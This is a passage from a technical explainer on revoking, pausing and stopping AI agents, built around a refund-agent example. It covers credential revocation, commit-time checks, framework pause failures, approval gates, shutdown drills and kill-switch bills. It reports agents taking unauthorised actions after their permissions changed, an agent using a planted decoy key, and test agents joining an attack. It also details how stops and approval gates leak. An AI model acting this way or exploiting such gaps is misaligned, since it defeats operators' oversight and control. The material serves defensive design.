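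The shop can avoid the delay by leaving the tool list unchanged, refusing refund calls at the dispatcher, and adding a message at the end of the context to tell the agent that refunds are closed. The server then has to process only the new message. If the agent keeps trying to issue refunds, removing the tool may be worth the three-second delay. Even then, the dispatcher should start refusing calls first, because the refusal takes effect while the server is still reprocessing the context.

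### How long a cancelled key keeps working

How quickly cancelling a key takes effect depends on how the outside service checks credentials. Many services accept a token, a signed piece of data that specifies who may do what and until when. A service can check the signature and expiry time by itself. This offline check is fast, but it can't detect a cancellation, so a cancelled token still works until it expires. In an online check, the service checks with the issuer that the token is still valid. Cancellation then takes effect at once, but each call has to wait for a network round trip.

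In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) consider tokens extremely hard or even impossible to revoke when services check them only offline. They think the delay of an online check is usually worth accepting.

*VERA* (2026), which concerns agents that delegate work to each other, gives a formula for how many calls can still get through:

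stale calls = *v* × (*T* + *d*)

Here *v* is the number of calls per second, *T* is the token's lifetime and *d* is the time the revocation takes to spread. If an agent makes two calls a second with a 300-second token and *d* is close to zero, it can make up to 600 calls after the revocation. If the revocation comes at a random moment in the token's life, half the lifetime remains on average, enough for 300 calls. A 20-millisecond online check on each call would prevent nearly all of them and add 0.8 seconds to a 40-call run.

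The original refund run lasts two minutes, so a five-minute (300-second) token issued at the start is still valid when the run ends. If the service checks the token offline, cancelling it after call 23 stops none of the 17 remaining calls.

A service can also check for revocation online and reuse each answer for a few seconds. If an agent makes two calls a second and answers are reused for up to five seconds, at most ten calls could follow a revocation, and a 20-second run would need about four checks instead of 40. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), a design for agents that manage computing infrastructure, requires such a limit on stored answers. If a network failure prevents the component that executes actions from getting fresh revocation data, the component refuses all high-consequence actions.

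*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a white paper from the OpenID Foundation, suggests limiting the number of operations a token allows instead of relying only on a time limit. A token good for five refunds allows at most five more, however late the revocation arrives. This requires counting each use, and if several services accept the token, they have to share the count.

### Credentials that need a heartbeat

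*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes a compromise for agents that start sub-agents. The parent agent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, every ten seconds. A sub-agent must include a recent heartbeat whenever it proves its identity to a service. The service verifies the signature with a stored public key and compares the heartbeat's time with its own clock, so it doesn't need to contact the issuer. When the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop too, and the sub-agents lose access without anyone having to contact them.

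The longest time a sub-agent can continue is

*W* ≤ *W*ₘₐₓ + Δ + ε

where *W*ₘₐₓ is the maximum age of a heartbeat, Δ is the interval between heartbeats and ε is the difference between the clocks. With a maximum age of 30 seconds, a ten-second interval and matching clocks, this is 40 seconds.

| Check | Most calls after revocation, at two a second | Time added to 40 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, one-hour token | 7,200 | Almost none |
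| Offline, 300-second token | 600 | Almost none |
| Heartbeat | 80 | 0.26 seconds |
| Online, answer reused for five seconds | 10 | About 0.08 seconds |
| Online at every call | Only calls already past the check | 0.8 seconds |

The heartbeat figure uses the 6.5 milliseconds per tool call that Deochake measured with real agents. A faster implementation took 0.26 milliseconds. Even so, an online check that caches results briefly lets fewer calls through than the heartbeat does, as long as the network works. The heartbeat is most useful when a service can't reach the issuer or the operator can't reach the sub-agents.

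In one test, five workers running GPT-4o-mini made 48 more calls in the 11.9 seconds after the parent stopped, and none after that. With one-hour tokens, they made 175 calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for almost an hour. In a hierarchy of 49 agents, all 48 below the root lost access within 16 seconds, under the 20-second limit. A worker prompted to ignore authentication errors kept trying after revocation, but all ten attempts failed.

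Deochake claims a 90-fold improvement by comparing 40 seconds with an hour. Against a 300-second token, the improvement is 7.5-fold. The method also relies on accurate clocks. If a service's clock is 30 seconds slow, the limit grows to 70 seconds. Fast clocks and lost heartbeats cause false refusals. In a simulation where 10% of heartbeats were lost, services wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts. An attacker who steals the parent's signing key can produce heartbeats until someone updates every service over the network.

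The shop can't make its payment provider do any of this. It could put its own gateway in front of the provider and check heartbeats there, but then the provider's real key has to stay inside the gateway, where the agents can't get it.

### Sub-agents, queues and scheduled jobs

By call 23, the refund agent may have passed on some of its authority. Suppose it has asked a sub-agent to write to customers, queued six refunds for the evening and started a job that retries failed payments. Cancelling the agent's own key may not stop any of this work.

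In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) trace authority from the user through the operator, the main agent and its sub-agents to the tool. They argue that the check at the tool should establish whose authority a call uses and whether that authority covers the call. A valid credential isn't enough, because a sub-agent's token may still be valid when the shop has just withdrawn the permission behind it.

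If each token identifies the grant it came from, a service can trace the token back through the chain of grants. In Subramanian and Sengupta's proposal, a traveller gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000, and the coordinator passes smaller budgets to agents that book flights and hotels. If the traveller revokes the coordinator's grant, the booking services can see that it was revoked and refuse the sub-agents too. This works as an emergency stop only if the services check the grants online. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* describes revoking a chain of offline tokens as a largely unsolved problem.

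Cancelling everything further down the chain can also remove too much access. The sub-agent that writes to customers may also work for the delivery desk under a separate permission. *VERA* therefore revokes one link between two agents and lets an agent keep its access if another valid path supports it.

A sub-agent that is offline during the revocation may come back with an old token. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, address this by checking an agent's whole line of descent each time it tries to act. If an ancestor's grant has been revoked, the agent's next protected action fails, however late it comes. The rule also covers copies and later versions of an agent, which would otherwise each inherit the same budget.

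### Received is not the same as enforced

An issuer that relies on messages must get the revocation to every gateway that accepts the credential, and confirmation of delivery is weak evidence that the gateways have acted on it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide the process into six stages. The issuer records the revocation (C0), queues a message (C1) and gets an acknowledgement of delivery (C2). A receiver stores the message (C3), every gateway installs the block (C4), and no forbidden effect commits during a stated period (C5). Liu and colleagues call a revocation complete only if there is evidence for C0, C4 and C5.

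The argument compares two runs with identical records up to C3. In one, every gateway then installs the block. In the other, one gateway never gets the message from the receiver and lets a call through. Anyone who reads only the records up to C3 must give both runs the same verdict, so no one can establish from those records alone that a revocation worked.

Liu and colleagues reproduced the second case on 16 cloud servers. Two receivers each served four gateways. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the revocation, but the researchers blocked one receiver's connection to its gateways. In every repetition, 112 of 225 calls still went through and changed a file or a database. The researchers had assigned exactly 112 calls to the four gateways they cut off, so the result doesn't estimate how often revocation fails. It shows that delivery and storage can look successful while half the gateways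 are still accepting calls.

In another test, an agent lost its permission after its first tool call. When the block reached the gateways, the agent made 31 more calls over 20 runs, and all of them failed. The agent made 344 calls and caused 145 changes when the block reached only the receiver. The refusals probably led the agent to give up early, which would explain much of the difference in calls.

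After the shop cancels a key, it can easily test the revocation by sending a harmless request with the old key through each gateway. It can treat the revocation as unfinished until every gateway has refused the request.

A company also faces a legal risk if its business partners don't hear about the revocation. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), revocation ends an agent's actual authority, but at common law a company that has presented the agent as authorised can remain bound to someone who deals with the agent in good faith. A supplier that accepts the agent's order a minute after the revocation may therefore be able to enforce it against the shop. The shop should record when it notified each partner as well as when it cancelled the key.

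### When nothing more can follow

Earlier calls may still have consequences even when every gateway refuses new ones. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an operator who cancels a task, revokes its token and sees its process exit. But a queue has already accepted a message from the task, and a remote worker can still act on it.

They define the state such an operator wants as root-scoped authorization quiescence. The root is the original grant, such as the shop's permission for this refund run. Quiescence means that nothing can cause a new protected effect under that grant, and that the operator has accounted for everything that got through earlier and was still open when the grant was revoked. Other processes may continue under other grants, and past effects remain in place.

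Getting there takes two steps. First, a cut retires the grant in a central record, so that nobody can issue or pass on new authority under it. Then each outside service installs a fence, after which it refuses any action that depends on the retired grant. For every service *p*, and every relevant action *k* that it accepted under the grant,

cut ≺ fenceₚ and *k* ≺ fenceₚ

where ≺ means "comes before". Each service records its fence and its accepted actions in one log, so nobody has to compare clocks between services.

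Three more conditions complete the definition:

- The service gives an exact receipt for each action it accepted before the fence that was still open at the cut or came after it.
- Every message in transit at the cut has a known outcome. A covered destination accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired.
- Any work that continues has switched to another current grant that is sufficient without the retired one.

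The condition on messages is necessary because two services can both correctly report an empty queue while a message is travelling between them.

The protocol returns one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" requires all the evidence. "Not quiescent" means someone has found a live task, message or permission. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory. A timeout never changes either of the last two verdicts to "quiescent".

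Zhu and Wang tested the two steps with a worker that had already scheduled an effect. The worker acknowledged a cancellation and then presented the effect anyway. The effect went through in both runs with cancellation alone and in the one run with a cut but no fence. With both a cut and a fence, the service refused the effect in two runs. It also refused the effect after a restart, and when a process that had started before the cut presented it. All 17 test cases ended as the researchers had specified, and a separate checker rejected all 44 deliberately corrupted records.

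These tests used harmless records and no real provider. They support the logic of the design, but it's hard to say how many services could take part, because each one has to install a fence and list what it accepted beforehand. If a service can't do this, the correct verdict is "indeterminate", possibly permanently, which doesn't help a shop that needs to close its books.

### Checking permission at the commit point

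After the dispatcher checks an approval, someone may withdraw it before the action commits. PORTICO has the same limitation when it processes several requests at once, unless it rechecks each handle immediately before the action takes effect. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorization, in which the service that makes a change checks the permission and makes the change in one indivisible operation, so nothing can happen between the two steps.

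The permission has to include five things:

- an approval that is still in force
- up-to-date facts, such as the version of the order that the approval was based on
- completed prerequisites
- an exact match between the approved action and the requested one
- a route to the action that nobody has cancelled

All five must belong to the same justification. Suppose a clerk approves a €40 refund, and the order then changes. A second clerk approves the refund for the new version but later withdraws that approval. The first approval is still in force, and the new version of the order is current. A system that checked these facts separately could allow the refund, even though no approval still in force covers the current order.

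Often one service holds the approvals and another makes the payment, so they can't check the approval and pay in a single operation. The approval service then issues a reservation that permits one exact action, works once and soon expires. The payment service uses up the reservation as it pays. If a clerk withdraws the approval after the reservation is issued, that one payment may still go through, but only until the reservation expires.

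Santos-Grueiro found 17 security advisories from three agent products that describe such failures, all since fixed. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered the action that followed. In the other five, the approval stayed in effect after a change that should have ended it, such as a rewrite of a script.

CommitGate, which implements the check, took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than a direct permission check. In tests with LangChain, a common agent framework, it refused 28 writes that the usual path carried out without permission. The model couldn't have prevented those writes, because it had no turn between the permission change and the write.

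When a model does get a turn, it needs to be told what has changed. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks with an explicit rule about permissions, then changed the permissions during the run. Without a notice, all five usually finished the task by taking unauthorised actions, even when they could have looked up the change. A timely notice prevented nearly all such actions by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma.

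A run can still produce something useful after a write is refused. In a set of coding tasks, agents fixed a bug and then tried to publish the code to production after their permission had ended. All 12 writes went through when the check covered only the state of the code, and none did with commit-time authorization. In 11 of the 12 cases without a notice, the blocked agents published to a staging environment instead. The instructions had named staging as a fallback, so the result may be less impressive than it seems, but operators can easily copy the approach.

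Commit-time authorization would catch call 23 if the approval named the right account, because the request wouldn't match it exactly. A general approval to "refund this customer's order" might not be enough. The payment provider would also have to take part in the check, because a check run by the shop just before it sends the request wouldn't cover the 400 milliseconds before the payment becomes final.

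### When the bank hasn't answered

Suppose the shop's payment provider is a bank, and the revocation takes effect there 300 milliseconds after call 23 leaves. No confirmation arrives. Several things could have happened:

| At the bank | Result of call 23 |
|---|---|
| The bank checked the key on arrival and doesn't check it again | It pays the wrong customer |
| The bank checks the key again just before it pays | It makes no payment |
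| A network delay held up the request until after the revocation | It makes no payment |
| The bank put the request in a queue that no longer depends on the key | It may pay minutes later |

The shop receives no response in each case. Confirmation that the revocation succeeded wouldn't help, because it would show only that the key was revoked, not what happened to the payment.

It also isn't enough to ask whether the bank has made the refund. An answer of "no such refund" after 500 milliseconds may be true and still be followed by a payment from the queue. Zhu and Wang's protocol avoids this by installing the fence first and checking for open work afterwards. Following that order, the shop should ask the bank:

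1. Has the bank blocked all further payments under the old key, including queued requests and retries?
2. Did it accept this request before the block, and what is its status now?
3. If it accepted the request, what amount and account did it record, and can the request lead to any further payment?

To find out what happened to the request, the shop needs a key that still works and a unique identifier for the request, which the harness should create and save before sending it. If one key covers both refunds and status queries, revoking it blocks both, so the shop needs a separate read-only key for status queries.

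If the bank confirms that the block is in place and that it never accepted the request, the shop can safely refund the right customer. If the bank accepted the request before the block, the shop has to let the payment settle and then seek compensation. If the bank can't answer, the result stays unknown, and the shop should mark the order so that no person or agent retries the refund, then check it against the bank statement later.

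### What should trigger revocation

A person is unlikely to revoke anything within 400 milliseconds, so the shop may want software to do it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design that keeps agents' keys in secure hardware, revokes a credential when its mandate expires, an administrator orders it, or the identity provider ends the session. It also revokes the credential if the agent fails a renewed integrity check, if there is a break in the agent's record of actions, or if a counter fails to increase, which suggests that somebody has copied the credential. The design sends and receives revocation notices through Shared Signals, an OpenID standard for reporting security events.

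Call 23 would not set off any of these triggers, because it comes from the right agent with a valid key. To catch it, the shop needs a trigger based on behaviour, such as a failed account check.

*Optional Traps* (2026) tested a behavioural trigger for revocation on attacking agents. The system offered them a decoy credential and revoked the access of any agent that used it. Three agents lost access 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the system offered the decoy. Most of that time passed before the agent used the decoy, and revocation followed immediately. The gateway denied the three agents' 58 later requests, while other agents kept their access.

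The decoy also caught an agent that was doing legitimate work. The agent had the correct key in its prompt, but it opened a debugging page, found the "leaked" key and used that instead. The number of attackers caught is too small to estimate how well the method works, but the false alarm is still informative because a decoy is supposed to be something no honest agent would use.

### Suspending and restoring permission

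Suspending a permission blocks its use but keeps it on record, while deletion removes it. Because automatic triggers can fire by mistake, they should usually suspend permissions and leave deletion to a person. But if an attacker may have copied the key, the shop should cancel it permanently.

A suspension can also be narrower than cancelling a key. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* describes a system that lets an operator suspend a class of action or a whole domain. The system checks for withdrawn authority both when it admits an action and when it executes one. The shop could suspend refunds and still let the agent look up orders. Each permission update has a higher number than the last, so a service can recognise and ignore an old "permitted" message that arrives late.

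Restoring permission should require new evidence from outside the model. In PORTICO, a closed grant reopens only after a fresh event from a trusted source, such as human approval or a new subgoal set by the orchestrator. The agent can't reopen it by asking again or giving a better reason. Zhu and Wang are stricter about the descendants of a revoked ancestor, which regain authority only through a new grant that doesn't derive from the revoked one. Under their rules, rolling an agent back to an earlier version restores neither its old grant nor any budget it has spent.

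For the refund agent, the shop should first find out what happened to call 23 and fix the account check if that caused the problem. It can then issue a new key, preferably with a limit on the number or size of refunds, and test it on one order. The dispatcher should start accepting refund calls before the shop puts the tool back on the model's list. Otherwise the dispatcher will refuse the agent's first call, and the agent may look for another way to issue the refund.

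A saved approval may take effect again when a suspended tool is restored. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examined eight production agents and found that a user's consent can remain usable after the situation that justified it has changed. It confirmed on three agent systems that an old approval could authorise a later action. Matching approvals to actions more precisely reduced the problem but didn't remove it. If a clerk once chose "always allow" for refunds, the shop should delete that approval during the suspension so that the agent has to ask again.

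## Pausing and stopping a run

Pausing or stopping an agent halts the whole run, whereas revoking a tool lets the agent continue with fewer powers. Whether anything more happens after an operator presses Stop depends on how the software implements the command, though operators usually assume that nothing will.

### What each command should mean

| Command | What it does to the run | What an operator expects |
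|---|---|---|
| Pause for approval | Suspends it until someone decides | Nothing that needs approval happens before the decision |
| Reject | Answers a pending request with a no | The rejected action never happens |
| Resume | Continues a paused run | No completed action happens again |
| Cancel | Ends it on request | Nothing lands after the software reports the stop |
| Time out | Ends it, or one call, at a deadline | Nothing lands after the software reports the timeout |
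| Shut down | Ends the process | This process sends nothing new |

Khan turns these expectations into four clauses, one each for approval, rejection and resumption, and one for both cancellation and timeouts. All four concern the commit point, so a tool may keep computing after a stop as long as it changes nothing outside. The clauses don't cover shutdown or guarantee that a clerk will ever answer a request.

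No vendor formally promises all of these clauses. Khan infers them from the controls' names and documentation. LangGraph's documentation, for example, describes a pause as halting "graph execution", and its examples pause before sending e-mails. A framework that breaks a clause may therefore be working as its developers intended, but that doesn't help an operator who has just rejected a refund.

### Four ways a stop fails

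Suppose a clerk has to approve every refund, and the model writes two calls in one reply. One refunds the wrong customer, and the other e-mails that customer to say the money is on its way. The framework starts both calls in the same step. The refund waits for approval, but the e-mail doesn't need approval, so the mail system accepts it. The framework returns control to the shop's application only after that, and the application then shows the clerk the refund request. The clerk rejects it, but the customer already has the e-mail promising the money.

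The problem is worse if a developer places the approval step alongside the refund instead of before it. The pause then suspends only the approval step, and the refund still goes out. Khan calls this failure a sibling leak. A faster response from the clerk couldn't prevent it, because in every failing test the effect was complete before anyone could answer.

An effect can also repeat when a run resumes. LangGraph restarts a paused step from its beginning. If a step issues a refund and then pauses to ask the clerk whether to add a voucher, the clerk's answer restarts the step. The code then issues a second refund before it reaches the voucher question again.

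Cancellation fails when the framework stops waiting for a tool without stopping the tool. Python programs often run a slow tool on a separate thread so that the rest of the program can continue, and cancelling the run may leave that thread running. For example, a shop's screen might show "cancelled" while the thread is still preparing a refund, which it sends a second later.

A deadline can cause the same failure even when no one pauses or stops the run. If the refund tool needs six seconds and the harness allows five, the harness reports a timeout and the refund goes through a second later. An agent that reads "timed out" may well try again and refund the customer twice.

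### Six frameworks

Khan tested each control with a tiny program with no language model, so a model's mistake could not explain a failure. He decided what would count as a failure before each test and got the same verdicts in at least three separate computing environments.

| Framework | Parallel effect lands during the pause | Effect repeats on resumption | Cancelled tool finishes anyway | Effect lands after the timeout |
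|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | No gate before execution | No result | Yes | It lands before a late timeout report |

Five of the six frameworks let the parallel effect through. They represent four independent designs, because two are the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for human input only after a tool has run, so it has no gate for the effect to bypass.

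The other columns show that developers can avoid some of these failures. Three frameworks keep a record of completed work and don't repeat it. OpenAI's toolkit doesn't allow a timeout on a tool that it can't interrupt. CrewAI technically meets the timeout guarantee, but only by waiting until the overdue work has taken effect before it reports the timeout.

Cancellation can work for one tool and fail for another, depending on how each is written. In the three Python frameworks Khan tested, it worked for tools written in Python's asynchronous style and failed for tools running on a worker thread. In LangGraph.js it failed for asynchronous tools too, because JavaScript has no way to interrupt that kind of task.

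To find the limits of the sibling leak, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with three to eight steps, including one approval gate and one to three effects. The pause held back none of the 577 effects scheduled at the same time as the gate, but it held back all 331 parallel effects scheduled for a later time and all 363 that came after the gate on its own path.

These counts describe a fixed rule in the scheduler, so the 100% doesn't measure how often a shop would lose money. A simple precaution is to make the e-mail wait for the refund's result, so that LangGraph won't send it during the pause.

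Changing to a more robust engine solves only part of the problem. Temporal, a system that records completed work so that a program can continue after a crash, did not repeat effects when a run resumed. But a parallel effect still occurred while the workflow waited for approval, and other effects occurred after a timeout and after some cancellations. Temporal's documentation contains no guarantee against these effects. A cancelled tool did stop if it regularly reported back to Temporal, because Temporal delivers cancellations through those reports.

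### How often agents trigger the leak

The leak happens only when the model writes the relevant calls together. Khan gave five models ten tasks, 100 times each, and counted how often they combined an action that would need approval with a harmless lookup. GPT-4o did so in 14% of the runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4%. The rate varied widely by task. GPT-4o's was 75% on one clean-up task and zero on a transfer task.

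He then connected four models to LangGraph and ran the three tasks most likely to cause trouble. The action went through during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, or 18%. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 for 56, Claude for 26 and DeepSeek for none. Whenever a model combined the calls, the action went through.

That last result is largely due to how the test was set up. The models combined a risky action with a lookup, but the test software then ran a fixed workflow that put the approval on one branch and the risky action on another. If a shop attaches the approval to the refund call itself, the refund waits and only the harmless lookup goes through. The 18% measures how often these models combined calls on selected tasks, not the share of refunds that escape approval.

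Two changes in one reply are more worrying, because the second may be an e-mail that nobody thought to put behind the gate. Khan wrote five tasks that each call for two actions, such as merging code and announcing it. GPT-4o issued both in the same reply in all 500 runs.

Ordinary work looked much safer. On retail and airline tasks from tau-bench, GPT-4o and a Claude model mostly looked things up in parallel and made changes one at a time. Of 71 batches of calls that included an action needing approval, none also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o combined two changes in nine of its 52 batches, while Claude never did. The fault was therefore mostly not triggered, but only because of the models' habits. In 45 of the 115 retail tasks, the correct solution needs at least two changes, so a model with different habits would have plenty of opportunities to trigger it.

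Khan also searched public issue trackers and found 13 incidents in which one of these controls had failed. Six involved repeated work, and two involved cancelled runs that continued. The other five involved parallel approvals, but none was a report of an action going through while somebody was deciding. Such cases may be rare, or operators may not have noticed them.

### A gate outside the framework

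When one call needs approval, a framework that runs calls in parallel has three options for the other calls that change something. It can hold them all, let them through, or require permission for each one at the point where it takes effect. Anthropic's toolkit avoids much of the problem by making changes one at a time. Khan chose the third option and built SoundGate, a small program that runs outside the framework.

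A wrapper around each tool sends the gate the run's identifier, a key that names the action, and a mark if the action needs approval. The gate then goes through these checks in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this action in this run, it refuses the duplicate.
3. If someone has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until someone decides.
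5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

The wrapper performs the action only after the gate releases it. A thread that survives a cancellation can still prepare the refund, but the gate blocks it from sending the money. The framework's scheduling faults remain, but they no longer matter for actions that go through the gate.

A key such as "refund for order 4417" lets the gate detect a repeated refund after the run resumes, whereas with a new random number for each attempt, the gate would treat the repeat as a new action and release it. But if a customer is owed two separate refunds on order 4417, the gate will block the second as a duplicate unless the key also names the item.

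The gate also holds only the actions the shop has marked. An unmarked e-mail would still go out while the clerk considered the refund, so the shop must mark it too or send it after the refund.

In a repeat of the 1,200 live runs with the gate in place, no action went through during the pause. In 20 tau-bench retail tasks where the software approved everything immediately, the gate released all 20 changes, adding a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each and at most 3.3. A refund run with ten changes would take about 11 milliseconds longer, not counting the time a clerk needs to decide.

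This works only if every effect passes through the gate. The wrapper takes 22 lines of Python, but finding every tool in a large program that changes something is much more work, and one forgotten tool bypasses the gate unnoticed. Khan therefore also tested operating-system rules that let a tool's process contact only the gate, so that a forgotten tool fails with an error. These network rules don't cover files or shared memory, which need their own restrictions. The shop would also have to give approved refunds a permitted route to the bank.

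The gate can't recall an action it has released, so a payment already sent when the shop cancels the run can still go through after the run is reported as stopped. The shop's screen would be more accurate if it showed "stopped, one request outstanding" until the bank confirms the outcome.

If the gate is down, the wrapper refuses the action. If nobody answers an approval request, the gate holds the action indefinitely unless the team adds a timer that rejects the request. Khan tested such a timer with a half-second limit, and the gate refused an approval that arrived after that.

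The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher, but its code and logs are available to check. The framework tests need no paid access to a model, so anyone who doubts a verdict can repeat the test fairly cheaply. The verdicts apply to the versions tested, and later releases may behave differently. The evidence for the gate's rules is unusually thorough. Khan proved them in a mathematical model and compared the working program with that model over 12 million operations. This process exposed two bugs, one of which could have released the same action twice.

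### The argument for a stop button

The usual case for a stop button has four premises:

1. Someone notices the problem in time.
2. They can tell which agent is causing it.
3. That agent's process is the source of all further effects.
4. Stopping does less harm than continuing.

If all four hold, pressing the button is clearly right. They often hold only in part.

Even a late stop prevents any calls that would have followed it. If an operator needs five seconds to see a problem and press Stop, the refund agent makes only one or two more calls in that time. An agent that makes 300 calls a minute could make 25, enough to finish the 17 left in the run after call 23. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

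Identifying which agent to stop takes preparation. If five refund agents share one service account, the bank's records show the account but not which run used it. The shop can stop all five, which is safe but also ends four good runs. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* collects advice from security companies, including keeping an inventory of all agents and giving each its own identity, separate from that of the person who started it. It also raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT has the authority to stop an agent that is part of a software product. The shop should settle this before anything goes wrong.

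### What continues after the process ends

The weakest of the four premises is that all further effects come from the process. Sub-agents, queued refunds or retry scripts the agent left behind can continue without it.

In August 2026, the NCSC advised organisations to keep the ability to shut agents down, as MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) reported. The advice goes further than ending a process. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, organisations should be able to halt autonomous activity at once, if necessary by restricting the agent's network access and its communication with the model. The two cuts stop different things:

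| What the shop cuts | New decisions by the model | A retry script the agent started | Requests the bank already has |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | Stop | May continue | Continue |
| The link to the model | Stop | Continues | Continue |
| The machine's network access | Stop, unless the model runs on that machine | Can't reach the bank | Continue |

Cutting the link to the model stops the agent from generating new actions, but the harness may still carry out calls it has already received. Cutting network access stops those calls and the script. It also prevents that machine from checking call 23 with the bank, so the shop needs another machine for status queries. Neither cut stops a sub-agent on a different server or a refund the bank has queued. Cancelling the credentials stops some of these.

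The NCSC also recommends denying agents network access by default, except for the connections they need, as DIGIT reports. Its scale for network restrictions has four levels, from unrestricted access to a locally hosted model with no outside access. At the strictest level, cutting the outside connection wouldn't stop the agent, because the model runs inside the shop's network. The shop would have to stop the model's server or cut the internal connection. The NCSC warns that agents might find and exploit weaknesses in technical controls, which is a good reason to keep the switch on a system the agent can't reach.

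A stop also has to reach every agent in a group. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents that were meant to work separately took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so stopping any one of them would have achieved little. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* draws the same lesson and proposes a stand-down drill. The organisation orders its agents to stop while they are working as a team, then checks that they have stopped acting and can no longer access any system. Agents should get no system access until they pass the drill.

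For the refund team, a drill could run as follows:

1. The shop starts the agent and its sub-agents in a test system with a dummy bank and mail server, and waits until they have calls in flight and refunds in the queue.
2. It orders the whole team to stop and notes the time.
3. It sends a harmless request with each agent's credentials, which should fail.
4. It watches the dummy bank's records until the evening queue has run, and notes when the last effect landed.

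The bank's records are better evidence that payments have stopped than the agents' replies, because an agent can acknowledge the order to stop while its script keeps retrying payments. Ten minutes without a payment is also weak evidence if queued payments don't run until six o'clock.

One successful drill isn't much evidence either. A stop that fails one time in ten will pass a single drill 90% of the time. The shop would need 29 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10%, and that would apply only to the kinds of work it had tested. Most organisations seem not to have run even one drill. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79% lacked a tested way to shut down a running agent in real time.

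Commercial products for this purpose include Nvidia's Sentry, which IT Brew says launched in September 2026 and is meant to monitor and quarantine agents that go outside their boundaries.

### When stopping does more harm

Stopping the refund agent is usually harmless, because customers can wait a few hours for their money. But if an agent is moving the shop's payment system to a new server and has already switched off the old one, killing it would leave the shop unable to take payments. It would be better to let the agent finish or reverse the move under supervision, unless an attacker controls it.

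The shop can prepare for this by choosing a safe state, in which the agent takes no action and waiting does no further harm. For the server move, that could be any moment when one of the two servers is working. An ordinary Stop would then take the agent to the nearest safe state, and a separate emergency command would stop everything immediately. The operator needs to know which of these the button triggers.

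Stopping a system can do more harm when more people depend on it. If a provider shuts down a widely used model, it interrupts every business that relies on it. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a shutdown switch triggered too aggressively, or without clear standards, could itself cause economic harm.

### Legal duties to be able to stop a system

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit decisions. Once the Act's rules for these systems apply, the people overseeing one must be able, where appropriate, to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. A refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but the requirement makes sense for it too, because it addresses the state the system is left in after a stop.

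In the United States, the duty exists only in proposals. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House of Representatives bill, would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and companies that offer those systems to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. The government could change both definitions by regulation.

These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users, suspend individual accounts and shut the system down. Under the bill, the government would also have to consider a graduated approach, in which a company might first slow the model, disable one capability or move services to an earlier version. Regulators would have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

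The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such measures after a "covered incident", such as unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Some incidents count regardless of how much harm they cause, including interference with a shutdown instruction and the pursuit of a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. Incidents during structured tests don't count, even though an agent can break out of a test.

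Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order, and the government would have no switch of its own. The company would have to act as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, and confirm that it had complied. The government would then verify its compliance. An appeal wouldn't suspend the order. Violating these emergency provisions could cost up to $20 million a day.

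US House of Representatives records show that the bill was introduced on 23 July 2026. Senator John Kennedy, sponsor of the separate AI Emergency Button Act, says his bill would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and let the company decide whether to use it. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate on 16 September to fast-track the bill by unanimous consent. Senator Rand Paul objected that such a broad mandate could reach search engines and medical software. A single objection blocks that procedure but doesn't defeat the bill. Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in the House on 24 September. According to ITPro, it could be months before any such bill becomes law.

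None of this would let the refund shop stop a run completely. If a provider stops its model under the Kill Switch Act, the agent loses its link to the model, but the retry script keeps running and the bank still processes the refunds in its queue, just as when the shop cuts the link itself. The provider must notify users only "to the extent practicable", so the shop may first learn of the stop when it finds that its agent has halted partway through a run.

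## Returning the agent to its task

After someone corrects, restricts or pauses an agent, its task is usually unfinished. The refund run still has 17 calls left after call 23. The shop has to decide where the agent should resume and what to do about the effects it has already caused.

### Five ways to go on

| Way | What happens | What the shop must have recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with a correction | The agent keeps its context and surroundings and receives a message | The steps so far, in enough detail to name the mistake |
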